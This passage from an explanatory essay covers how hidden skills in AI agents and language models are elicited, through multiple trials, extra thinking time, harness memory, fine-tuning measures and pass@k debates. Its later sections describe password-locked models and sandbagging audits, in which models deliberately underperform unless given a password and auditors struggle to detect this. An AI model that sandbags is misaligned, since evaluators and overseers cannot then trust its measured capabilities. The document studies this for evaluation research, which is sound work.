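The team scored AdA on 1,000 generated held-out tasks by comparing its reward in the last trial with that of a fine-tuned copy. More trials improved this score on over 80% of the tasks. The biggest gain came between one trial and two, but AdA continued to improve up to 13 trials and not beyond. A version with a longer memory, trained on up to 24 trials, kept adapting for more than half an hour. The team plots the first- and last-trial scores as curves without stating the medians in the text, so there is no single figure for the gap between them.

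AdA did as well on a single trial as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not harmed its zero-shot score. It scored the same on its first trial whether it had one trial or eight. Every trial starts from the same state, apart from the direction the agent faces, so AdA would have repeated its first-trial score if the team had wiped its memory between trials. Its improvement over later trials must therefore come from what it remembered.

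The team also recruited 100 people to play the 30 hand-authored single-player tasks, after 23 practice tasks. Because people remember tasks they have played, each person attempted each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. Both AdA and the people improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rates of improvement are easier to compare than the scores.

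People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, but AdA could not. The player must bring two objects together by pushing them with a third, because lifting or touching either one destroys it. The team says such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA did solve a version of Small Workstation that people could not, in which the player must carefully handle eight objects on top of a plateau.

### Why a single attempt measures something different

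Another of the 30 tasks, 3 Spheres Jumbled, has three spheres, one of which produces the goal object when the player holds it. The player has time to reach only one sphere per trial. On the first trial, even a perfect agent can only guess, so it succeeds a third of the time.

On the second trial, a perfect agent returns to the right sphere if it has found it and otherwise picks one of the other two. Its chance of success is now

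1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3,

and on the third trial it always succeeds. An agent without memory succeeds a third of the time on every trial. A single-attempt test gives these two agents the same score.

The perfect agent's third-trial score is partly the result of new learning. Its weights could not have contained the answer, because the designers chose the right sphere for this task and kept the rule hidden. The weights did contain a way to search and use the results. A test with several attempts therefore measures how quickly an agent can find out what it needs to know, while a single-attempt test measures how well it does without finding out first. AdA's improvement shows that it had a general skill at learning new tasks, but not that it already knew how to solve each one.

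How the tester counts successes also matters. The agent without memory has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials (1 − (2/3)³), even though it learns nothing. The Adaptive Agents Team avoided this problem by scoring only the last trial.

### Showing AdA the solution

A demonstration can replace some of the exploration. The team let a fine-tuned agent control the first trial while AdA received the observations as if it were playing. AdA then played the remaining trials itself. It had never trained with such demonstrations, but on the median task it did better with one than without, at every number of trials. It still did not match the demonstrator's performance.

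| Task | What it requires | Result of the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Hold Up High | Following a short path to a pyramid | Helped |
| Match Colours | Triggering one hidden rule | Perfect score |
| Find the Cube | Following a long, winding path | No improvement |
| Three Steps | Triggering three hidden rules | AdA remembered only some of the rules |
| Small Workstation | Triggering five rules among crowded objects | AdA forgot rules and knocked objects out of place |
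| Antimatter | Destroying some spheres and hiding others from each other | AdA destroyed spheres but did not immediately hide the rest |

The team thinks the demonstration for Find the Cube was probably too long for AdA's memory. In theory that memory reached back 1,800 timesteps, six times the length of the longest trial, but AdA had direct access only to the most recent 300. The number of rules did not always determine how well AdA did. It performed optimally on one task with three rules, where the objects for the last rule were close together.

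The team also tried expert human demonstrations on six tasks. These did not help with Spacer Tool or with Transform to Transport, where the player has to turn a fragile object into one it can carry and then change it back. Fine-tuning had also failed on both tasks. AdA probably did not have the skill for Spacer Tool, since several attempts, fine-tuning and a demonstration all failed, although longer fine-tuning might still have taught it.

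A human demonstration helped AdA in a task where it had to fetch a yellow cube. The cube is visible from the starting point but out of sight by the time the path forks, with a black cube to the left and the yellow one to the right. AdA tended to go to the black cube. In the next trial after the demonstration, it went to the yellow cube and scored higher than the human had. AdA could have seen the yellow cube from the starting point, so the demonstration mainly corrected a habit. This comes close to the definition of a latent skill, although the demonstration also showed AdA the route.

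### Extra time for a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on the game by reinforcement learning. The network solved more levels when they gave it extra computation time by repeating the first picture of the level.

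In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a new copy of this network and examined what happened during the extra steps. The network updates its memory three times per timestep, so six extra steps give it 18 more updates before its first move. It normally solved 76.6% of a set of levels harder than most of those it had trained on. Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, to about 80% if that figure is relative or 81% if it is in percentage points. The net gain equals 15% to 20% of the levels it had been failing. More than 16 extra steps made it do slightly worse.

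Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed the effect on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels, using up to five extra steps.

Extra time is a cleaner test of a hidden skill than extra attempts, because during extra time the agent sees the same picture of the level at every step and can't try anything out. Anything it adds to its plan must come from that picture and its frozen weights.

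Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a simple probe to read the network's memory and predict where the agent would push each box. During the extra steps, the predicted plan grew longer and matched the agent's later moves better. When the researchers altered the memory to change the plan, the agent often changed its moves accordingly, so the network was using this information. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box into place about four steps too early without them.

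The agent sometimes gave itself this time by walking in a circle without touching a box, despite a small penalty for every step. Six extra thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. *Pacing Outside the Box*, the researchers' account for a wider audience, describes the agent finding a solution during the extra time and then carrying it out immediately.

Most of the benefit of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million of 2 billion training steps. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) report in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that it then slowly faded, but only on the easier levels. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the agent had become better at judging when to take its time on those levels. A smaller elicitation gap can therefore mean that an agent has learned to use a skill without help.

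Waiting helps only a network that can carry its calculations from one step to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network without memory, which starts over at every step, so showing it the same picture again can't improve its plan.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the goal and rules by acting, and the score compares the number of actions it took with the number people took. Humans can solve all the games.

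Testers connect an AI model to the games through a harness, software that controls the model's input and memory. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the visible notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's private reasoning between actions and to condense long histories (OpenAI calls this compaction).

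ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores on its Semi-Private games at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness's best score was 62.7% and the adapter's was 99.9%, but they came from different effort settings. With both at maximum effort, the adapter scored 35.9 points higher. The choice of setting does not explain the difference, because the adapter's worst score is 34 points above the Standard harness's best. The adapter runs also cost less.

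ARC Prize changed both memory features at once, so its results don't show how much each contributed. With reasoning effort set to none, the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet it scored 96.7%. Condensing the history may therefore account for much of the gain.

One reason to use Astra's 62.7% score is that it allows a fair comparison. It comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and all the information it needs to solve the games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. On that view, deciding what to write down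 is part of the ability being tested.

OpenAI had already argued for its own settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It trains its models to keep their private reasoning and runs them the same way in its products. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when both of OpenAI's features were on. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found an even larger gain in points.

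The 99.9% score is the better measure of what Astra's weights can do. The adapter gives the model no hints about a game and only lets it keep more of its own work. Under the Standard harness, Astra's score also depends on how well it manages with a kind of memory it was not trained to rely on. The Standard score of 62.7% is therefore useful for comparing models and for predicting how Astra would do in software that lacks OpenAI's features.

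This argument does not extend to every harness. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, which Astra used to build tools such as a maze solver. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. TNW also reports that another model, Claude Opus 5, went from 30.2% to clearing every level with an Nvidia harness, but it does not describe what the harness supplied, so we can't tell how much of the improvement to credit to the model.

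Astra had to learn how each game worked as it played, as AdA did with its hidden rules, so even a score of 99.9% doesn't measure what it knew beforehand. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, so it evidently learned quickly. ARC Prize cautions that these games have fixed rules and clear goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

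## Does fine-tuning reveal a skill or teach it?

Fine-tuning changes an agent's weights, unlike waiting longer or letting the agent remember more. A rapid gain after fine-tuning, such as the XLand agent's, therefore has at least three possible explanations.

When a skill appears only after fine-tuning, the agent may already have had the complete skill and lacked only something to trigger it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* created this situation deliberately by training language models to hide some skills unless the prompt contained a password. Or the agent may have had the components of the skill but never combined them. For example, it could open doors and carry boxes but had never put a box down to open a door. Finally, pre-training may only have made the agent a faster learner. In that case, it could already see, move and explore, which helps with almost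 any task, and it learned the rest during fine-tuning.

An untriggered skill clearly meets the definition of a latent skill, and faster learning clearly doesn't. Combining components is a borderline case, because the combination may be obvious or may be the hardest part of the task. All three matter to an assessor, since anyone else with the same half hour could produce the same result. But they lead to different expectations about other tasks. An agent with an untriggered skill might show it in response to an unusual prompt, while a fast learner needs somebody to train it.

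The explanations also predict different results in experiments.

| Test | Complete skill, not triggered | Components, not combined | Faster learner only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give an untrained network the same training | Learns much more slowly | Learns much more slowly | Learns much more slowly |
| Give the same training to an agent whose pre-training lacked the relevant experience | Learns much more slowly | Learns more slowly if it lacks a component | Learns about as fast |
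| Plot the learning curve | Jumps almost at once | Stays low until the agent finds the combination, then rises quickly | Rises gradually |
| Limit how many weights can change | Very few are enough | Depends on how complex the combination is | Many are needed |
| Let the original agent try many times | Occasional complete successes | Correct fragments and very rare successes | No more successes than other broadly trained agents |

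These are tendencies, and every one of them has exceptions.

### Hidden capabilities in concept space

A network can move from one of these conditions to another during training, as Park and colleagues found with their small image generators. They tracked each network through a concept space, where each axis represents one feature, such as colour or size. A network's position shows how often its pictures have the requested colour and how often they have the requested size. When asked for small blue circles, the combination missing from training, the network at first moved towards one of the classes it had seen, then turned sharply towards the right answer.

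The researchers suspected that the network gained the ability to combine colour and size at this turn, although its pictures were still wrong. They tested copies of the network from different points in training in three ways: with the ordinary prompt, with a prompt that exaggerated the colour, and with the change to the network's internal representations described earlier. In the second method, which they call overprompting, they might, for example, raise the blue value from 0.6 to 0.7 and lower red and green from 0.4 to 0.3.

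In all five runs, overprompting and the internal change both began to work after about 6,000 training steps. The ordinary prompt began to work at about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in the others. Before about 6,000 steps, none of the three methods produced small blue circles.

After the turn, the network apparently learned to connect the prompt with an ability it already had. Park and colleagues took the prompt-processing part of a fully trained network and put it into copies saved earlier in training. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the two unusual methods.

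The delay can be much longer. In a test on photographs of faces, ordinary prompts for a woman in a hat still failed after two million training steps, although changing the model's internal representations had begun to produce such pictures at around 500,000.

These experiments show that a skill can be complete but stay untriggered for a long time, at least in image generators. Classifier-free guidance, the method that made STEVE-1 collect more wood by exaggerating its goal, helped the image generators only after the turn, once they had the skill. If agents behave the same way, exaggerating a goal will bring out a skill that exists and do nothing for one that doesn't. But the results may not carry over to agents, because drawing a small blue circle combines only two independent features, while an agent may have to combine dozens of actions in the right order. The assessor will also rarely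 know which of the agent's internal numbers to change.

### Choosing the comparison

All three explanations predict that an untrained network will learn more slowly than the pretrained agent, so we can't tell which is right from the untrained network's failure to keep up. Even if it does catch up, the pretrained agent may already have had the skill. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, could surely build shelters before an untrained network caught up with them.

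A better control is an agent with equally long and varied pre-training that lacks the experience in question. Examples are the exploration agents in the hide-and-seek study and the version of Gato pre-trained only on images and text. If the control learns the new task as fast as the original agent, the experience it lacked can't explain the gain.

It is hard to know which training goals to leave out. To test whether the XLand agent already knew how to lead another player, Stooke and colleagues could have trained a control agent without any goal that depended on where another player stood. But the control would also have missed practice at watching other players, predicting them and getting out of their way. If it then learned to lead more slowly, the reason could be that the original agent already had the complete skill, or only that the control lacked one of its components. The test is therefore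 best at identifying an agent that is merely a fast learner. It would also be expensive, because it requires training the agent all over again.

### What the learning curve can show

A sudden early gain, like that of Tolman and Honzik's rats, suggests that the agent already had most of the skill. The learning curve is harder to interpret when the reward is all-or-nothing, because the score stays flat until the agent first succeeds and may then rise quickly. The agent could have been searching for a way to combine its components, or it could have succeeded by chance and then learned quickly. Averaging runs that jump at different times hides the jumps by blending them into a smooth slope.

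The speed of improvement also depends on the assessor's settings. An agent with an untriggered skill may improve slowly if each update to its weights is very small. Conversely, an early jump in score may come from a superficial change. For example, a language model may only have to learn to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12", which quickly raises its score on an automatically marked test without making it any better at arithmetic.

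### Measuring what was learned in bits

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) convert the learning curve into an amount of information. Their measure applies to models that learn from labelled examples, such as questions paired with correct answers. Before the model learns from an example, it assigns a probability to each possible label. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct label. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and 93% gives about 0.1 bits.

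The excess description length, or EDL, is

EDL = Σ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)].

The sum runs over the training examples. The term ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on example i just before the model is trained on it, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. EDL is thus the area between the learning curve and its final level.

The name comes from data compression. If Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a model, Alice can send Bob the labels one at a time, with both of them training their copies on each label before she sends the next. A label takes few bits to send if the model already gives it a high probability, and more if it doesn't. The total loss is the length of the message. EDL is that length minus the loss the finished model would still have, which leaves the information that improved the model's predictions on new examples. If the labels are random,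 EDL is about zero however long the training lasts, because memorising them doesn't help with anything else.

Suppose that a model trains on 1,000 examples and its loss falls from 1.0 bits to 0.1. If the loss stays at 1.0 for the first ten examples and is 0.1 from then on, only those ten count, and

EDL = 10 × (1.0 − 0.1) = 9 bits.

If the loss falls in a straight line over all 1,000 examples, it is on average 0.45 bits above its final level, and

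EDL ≈ 1,000 × 0.45 = 450 bits.

The two models start and finish with the same loss, but the slower one had to take in fifty times as much information.

The paper's toy models agree with these totals. In one, a model has to be trained on each of K concepts once, and each adds Δ bits. With enough examples, the EDL approaches KΔ, which is 9 bits for ten concepts at 0.9 bits each. In another, the loss falls in a straight line over n examples from L bits above its final level. The EDL is then nL/2, which is 450 bits for 1,000 examples and L = 0.9. The paper also gives a formula for stopping partway down the line, but its result is too large by a factor of two because it adds up the losses as if they had not been falling. Applied to all 1,000 examples, it would give 900 bits.

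A small EDL can also mean that the model has learned very little. The next table shows the same two learners if training stops after 100 examples.

| Training examples | Fast learner's EDL | Slow learner's EDL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 bits (0.09 per example) | 4.5 bits (0.045 per example) |
| 1,000 | 9 bits (0.009 per example) | 450 bits (0.45 per example) |

After 100 examples the slow learner has the lower EDL, but its loss has fallen only to 0.91. An assessor therefore has to compare models with similar final performance, or track how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. EDL per example falls from 0.09 to 0.009 for the fast learner and rises from 0.045 to 0.45 for the slow learner, where it would start falling only after the model had nothing more to learn. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall as a sign that training elicits a skill, and an initial rise as a sign that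 training teaches one.

### Experiments on language models

Donoway and colleagues summarise companion experiments that found these patterns in language models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. One is especially useful because the researchers controlled what the model knew. They first taught it a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, then measured EDL on a target task that required the skill. The pattern changed from teaching to elicitation, and the model needed only a tenth to a hundredth as much information as it did without that training. Adding a skill is the reverse of removing experience from a control, and it takes much less work because it only requires a short course of extra training.

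*Bits That Count* (2026) reports experiments with EDL on a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. When a model already had the capability, a few bits from a single example could often recover a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model to perform comparably took orders of magnitude more bits.

One example can be enough when a model only has to select among skills it already has. Donoway and colleagues note that "What is 2 + 2?" could call for the answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model gives each a probability of one third, a single example with the answer "4" provides log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which is enough to identify the kind of answer wanted.

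However, a small number of bits doesn't prove that a model already knew the answer. In AdA's task with three spheres, finding out which one produces the goal object also takes about 1.6 bits, and the agent could not have known it in advance. EDL measures how much information was missing, which can be a new fact about the world or a hint about what the tester wants. So a low EDL is good evidence that fine-tuning did not extensively teach a new skill, but it can't distinguish a skill that had not been triggered from a set of components that lacked one simple fact.

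The measure has other weaknesses. It depends on the training settings, so a badly chosen learning rate can make elicitation look like teaching. It also averages over all test examples. A rule that lowers the loss by 1 bit on 1% of them lowers the average by only 0.01 bits, however important those cases are.

A more basic obstacle for most generalist agents is that EDL requires a correct label for every example, and a reward does not provide one. When an XLand agent earns nothing for an episode, the zero reward does not show which actions would have been right. Donoway and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. An assessor could plot the reward an agent loses while it is still learning, but the result would be in points, which are not comparable across tasks.

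EDL fits more naturally with agents that imitate recordings, such as Gato and OpenAI's Minecraft agent, because each recorded action serves as a label. But the theory assumes that examples are independent, and consecutive game frames are nearly identical. Predicting a player's actions well also doesn't guarantee winning the game.

### How many weights have to change?

Another way to limit what fine-tuning can teach is to let it change very few weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) did this with randomly chosen weights. Training only 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands or tens of thousands recovered 95%. This held for models of several sizes and families and for different kinds of task.

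If each weight is a 16-bit number, 100 weights can store at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That is very little room for a new skill, so most of what the model did after fine-tuning must have come from the unchanged weights. The 95% figure is less persuasive because 10,000 weights can store 160,000 bits, or about 20,000 characters, which is enough for a fairly detailed set of instructions.

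The result is informative only when changing a small number of weights is enough. Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all of a network's weights a little, even if the task needs only a small change, so the number of changed weights doesn't show whether the skill was already there. A failure with 100 random weights doesn't show that the skill was missing, because a different 100 might have worked. Even a success doesn't rule out that fine-tuning linked two components the network had never used together, since 100 weights might be enough to do that.

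### Has the original agent ever succeeded?

If an agent sometimes completes a task before fine-tuning, it was already able to produce the whole sequence of actions. Suppose that it succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts (p = 0.001) has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts (k = 1,000), which leaves a more than one in three chance that an assessor sees no success. An assessor who wants a 95% chance of seeing one needs about 3,000 attempts.

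Running many attempts in a simulator takes little compute. At 900 steps each, 3,000 attempts in XLand would take 2.7 million steps, less than 3% of the fine-tuning that Stooke and colleagues gave the agent. They would be much more work on a real robot, where somebody has to put the objects back each time.

A rare success may still be an accident. In Make Follow Easy, an agent that wanders for long enough will eventually cross the red floor with its follower close behind. To check for this, an assessor can give other broadly trained agents the same number of attempts. If they succeed just as often, we learn nothing particular about this agent from its success. The assessor can also move the red floor and see whether the successful path moves with it, as Harding and Sharadin's account suggests.

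Repeated failures are also hard to interpret. Some agents always choose their most probable action, so a thousand attempts from the same starting point may all be identical. An agent may also have a complete skill but never happen to use it without the right trigger. A password-locked model, for example, would need the password, and repeating a prompt without it would not help.

### The dispute over reasoning in language models

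Researchers have argued about a similar test for language models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to find solutions they could already reach.

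An invented example with two problems shows how the order can reverse.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training made the model much more reliable on problem A but removed its slim chance of solving problem B in a single attempt. With 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B.

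One objection is that a model can get the right answer without correct reasoning. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt (p = 0.001), and a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. The original models did much better than random guessing, but some of their successes on the hardest problems may have been luck. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would reduce the number of lucky successes counted.

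Another objection is that fine-tuning teaches a model to combine steps it already had. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, draw on work by Kong and colleagues (2026) and Yuan and colleagues (2026). On this account, earlier training gives a model the basic steps of reasoning, and reinforcement learning teaches it to choose and combine them, so it can solve problems unlike those it practised on.

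The two sides disagree partly about what counts as new. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in a million to 90%. The original model could produce the solution, but nobody would have found it in a realistic number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* would count this as a new capability if the original chance was below its lower bound ε and the final one above its threshold δ. By that standard, Yue and colleagues' result is strong evidence about problems that the original model solves in a few hundred attempts, but it doesn't show what happens when solutions are much rarer.

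### Terminal agents and the components they already had

Yao and colleagues tested the idea of combination on terminal agents, language models that work by typing commands into a computer. They distinguish skills, such as running a set of tests or installing a package, from behaviours that span several commands, such as checking the result before declaring the job finished. They started with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model that averaged 5.7 out of 100 on four sets of tasks. Training it to imitate recorded sessions raised the average to 12.5, and reinforcement learning raised it to 19.4.

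To find out what reinforcement learning had changed, the researchers used another model, GPT-5.4, to mark which of 60 skills appeared in the agent's work on each of 589 tasks, before and after training. Skills that tended to appear together before training still did so afterwards, with a correlation of 0.83. Which tasks the agent tackled with similar sets of skills changed much more, with a correlation of only 0.27. The agent had much the same skills as before but changed which ones it used on which tasks.

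This agrees with the explanation that the components were already present, but the gap between the two correlations probably exaggerates the contrast. The comparison of skills uses 589 tasks for each skill, so chance differences between attempts largely average out, whereas the comparison of tasks uses only 60 yes-or-no marks for each task. Two attempts by an unchanged agent would also differ, so the 0.27 should be compared with the correlation between two such attempts. The marks record only whether a skill appeared, so the agent may have become better at using a command without any change in the marks. They also cannot capture a skill missing from the list of 60.

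Another of their experiments is more persuasive. They trained agents by reinforcement learning on about 800 tasks from only two areas, debugging and system administration. The agents also improved in areas they had not practised, such as data handling and numerical work. The training can't have taught them much about those subjects, so it must have improved something that carries over, such as how they plan or check their work. This may still have been a new habit learned during training, and the gain could come from both that habit and skills the agents already had.

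Yao and colleagues also trained two copies of the model to imitate the same number of recorded sessions, about 13,600, but one copy's sessions covered a much wider range of skills. The two copies scored about equally well after this imitation training, but after reinforcement learning, the copy with the broader experience was well ahead. The XLand experiment lacked this kind of control.

A behaviour that accompanies success does not necessarily cause it. Agents that checked their work before finishing succeeded more often, so Yao and colleagues rewarded agents for checking. The agents checked more but did no better. Penalising them for repeating commands did improve their scores. An assessor who identifies a missing component by comparing successes with failures should therefore test whether supplying it helps.

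### Which explanations fit XLand and Kinetix?

The best-supported explanation for Make Follow Easy is that the XLand agent could already go to a floor of a given colour and lacked only the knowledge that the other player would follow it there. Picking out the goal of standing on the red floor from XLand's 200 or so simple statements takes less than 8 bits of information (log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6), which a few informative episodes could have supplied.

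But the agent had far more practice than that, and it may have learned more than the minimum. Faster learning remains a possible explanation, because an agent that had only explored XLand might have learned Make Follow Easy just as quickly. The agent may also have had an untriggered ability to lead other players, though nothing in the results particularly points to it.

The average gain over all the fine-tuned tasks probably has more than one cause. The agent already earned some reward on many of them, and fine-tuning may only have made it do so sooner or more often. On other tasks, the agent may have learned the layout of a world that never changed.

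The Kinetix task in which a car must reverse before its jump comes closest to showing a complete skill that the agent already had but seldom used. The agent originally succeeded in about 5% of attempts, so it had a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts, although some successes may have been lucky.

The agent is much less likely to have had a complete skill for the hard versions of Hopper and Walker, because it had probably never controlled a body like either one. Moving simpler bodies might have taught it a component of walking, or just given it a good starting point for learning to walk. Pre-training another agent on levels with thrusters and wheels but no motorised joints would help to decide between these. If that agent learned to walk as quickly as the first, experience with joints was not what helped.

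Kinetix pre-training doesn't always speed up learning. On Thruster-Large-Obstacles, the fine-tuned agent learned more slowly than the untrained network. Because pre-training helped on some levels and hindered learning on at least one, an assessor has to repeat these tests for each skill.

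## When does fine-tuning miss a skill that is there?

An agent can have a skill and still fail to show it after fine-tuning. It may never earn the reward it needs to learn from, it may lose the skill while practising something else, or its network may have become slow to learn anything new. In any of these cases, an assessor who sees only the final score could wrongly conclude that the agent never had the skill.

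To measure how often fine-tuning misses a skill, researchers need a model known to have that skill. They have mostly used language models to build these, and a single demonstration has often been enough to reveal the skill. Game-playing and robot agents often have to learn from reward instead, which is much less dependable.

### Language models with a locked skill

For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For example, a coding model with 7 billion weights imitated one with 1 billion unless it received the password. They then tried to recover the good answers by fine-tuning the models without the password. They could measure how much there was to recover by scoring the models with the password.

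On tasks with long answers, such as maths and programming problems, fine-tuning on one demonstration often recovered most of the locked performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a full written solution gives the model more information and is harder to memorise. If the model starts with no preference among four options, the correct letter gives it only 2 bits.

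Poor demonstrations worked less well, however many there were. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked model did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below what it scored with the password. On a task of explaining mistakes in code, even correct demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate them well. The gap nearly disappeared on every task when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate.

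Unlocking one skill also unlocked others. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned some models on 512 demonstrations from a single area of mathematics. They fine-tuned others, which had both mathematics and programming locked, on mathematics alone. The models usually did as well across all the locked areas as when they were trained on a mixture of them. This held even when each area had its own password, although the results varied more on multiple-choice questions. Demonstrations from an area that had never been locked were not very effective.

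To train without demonstrations, the researchers used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the locked performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak model was so poor that the locked model produced few correct answers to reinforce. A model that had learned to produce random words when not given the password did not recover at all.

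Even these results may make reinforcement learning look more reliable than it is. The weak models had been trained on good answers, so the locked models started with some correct behaviour. A naturally hidden skill might leave no such traces. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations. Assessors are most likely to lack good demonstrations when a model's hidden skill exceeds what people can do, which is also when missing the skill could matter most.

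The locks may also have been unusually easy to undo, because the researchers added them by fine-tuning models that already had the skill. In a toy task, small models that had been locked throughout training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the number was still small.

### Later tests of elicitation

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two teams against each other. One team prepared five language models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless they received a password. The other team had to work out which models had hidden abilities. It classified only one model correctly when it used prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and two when it could also train the models.

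Fine-tuning was better at recovering the hidden skills than at identifying which models had them. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both locked models, although the team ran out of time to try it on one of them and the researchers confirmed that result afterwards. But some ordinary models also improved by about ten percentage points. One locked model gained about 35 points on a hacking test, compared with only 13 from the password, so fine-tuning must have done more than remove the lock.

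In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. This is an extreme version of what may have happened in Make Follow Easy, where the other player always followed the XLand agent.

Training on one task did not always unlock others. The model with many locked tests improved on most of them after training on almost any one, but the model locked only on the hacking test did not improve on it after training on other tasks. An assessor who had trained that model only on other tasks would have missed its hacking skill, which one demonstration of the hacking task could recover.

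Two later papers recover locked skills without changing any weights. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that supplying the start of a model's answer partly recovers the skill. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method of altering the network's internal activity that matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models.

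The second method recovered nothing from models locked by circuit-breaking, which changes a model's internal representations as well as its answers when the password is missing. A method that works on one kind of lock may therefore fail on another, and it is even less certain to work on a skill that nobody hid on purpose.

### When the agent never earns a reward

The XLand agent had no demonstrations to learn from during fine-tuning, so it had to earn some reward before it could improve. Suppose that an agent succeeds once in 100,000 episodes and that its assessor can afford 111,000 episodes, the length of the XLand fine-tuning. If the episodes are independent, the chance that it never succeeds is

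(1 − 1/100,000)^111,000 ≈ e^(−1.11) ≈ 0.33.

About a third of such runs would end without a single reward. The outcome depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds at the start.

| Success rate before fine-tuning | Expected successes in 111,000 episodes, without learning | Chance of no success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.1 | About 1 in 66,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 89% |

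A zero-shot test of a few hundred episodes would almost certainly give all three agents a score of zero.

One success may not be enough, because it has to come early enough to leave time for practice. The agent in the middle row has only a 43% chance of succeeding in the first half of its budget. A single rewarded episode among many thousands may also change the weights too little to make a second success much more likely. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this agent needs about 300,000 episodes. That would take about 80 minutes at the speed of the XLand experiment but would be impractical on a real robot.

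More sophisticated training methods do not necessarily help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compares four ways of training a language model by reinforcement learning on a task it never solved at the start. Two of them estimate the value of intermediate steps, which might provide feedback before the model reaches a full solution. None of the four earned any reward, although the researchers trained those two for about five times as long as the others. All four methods solved the task when the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

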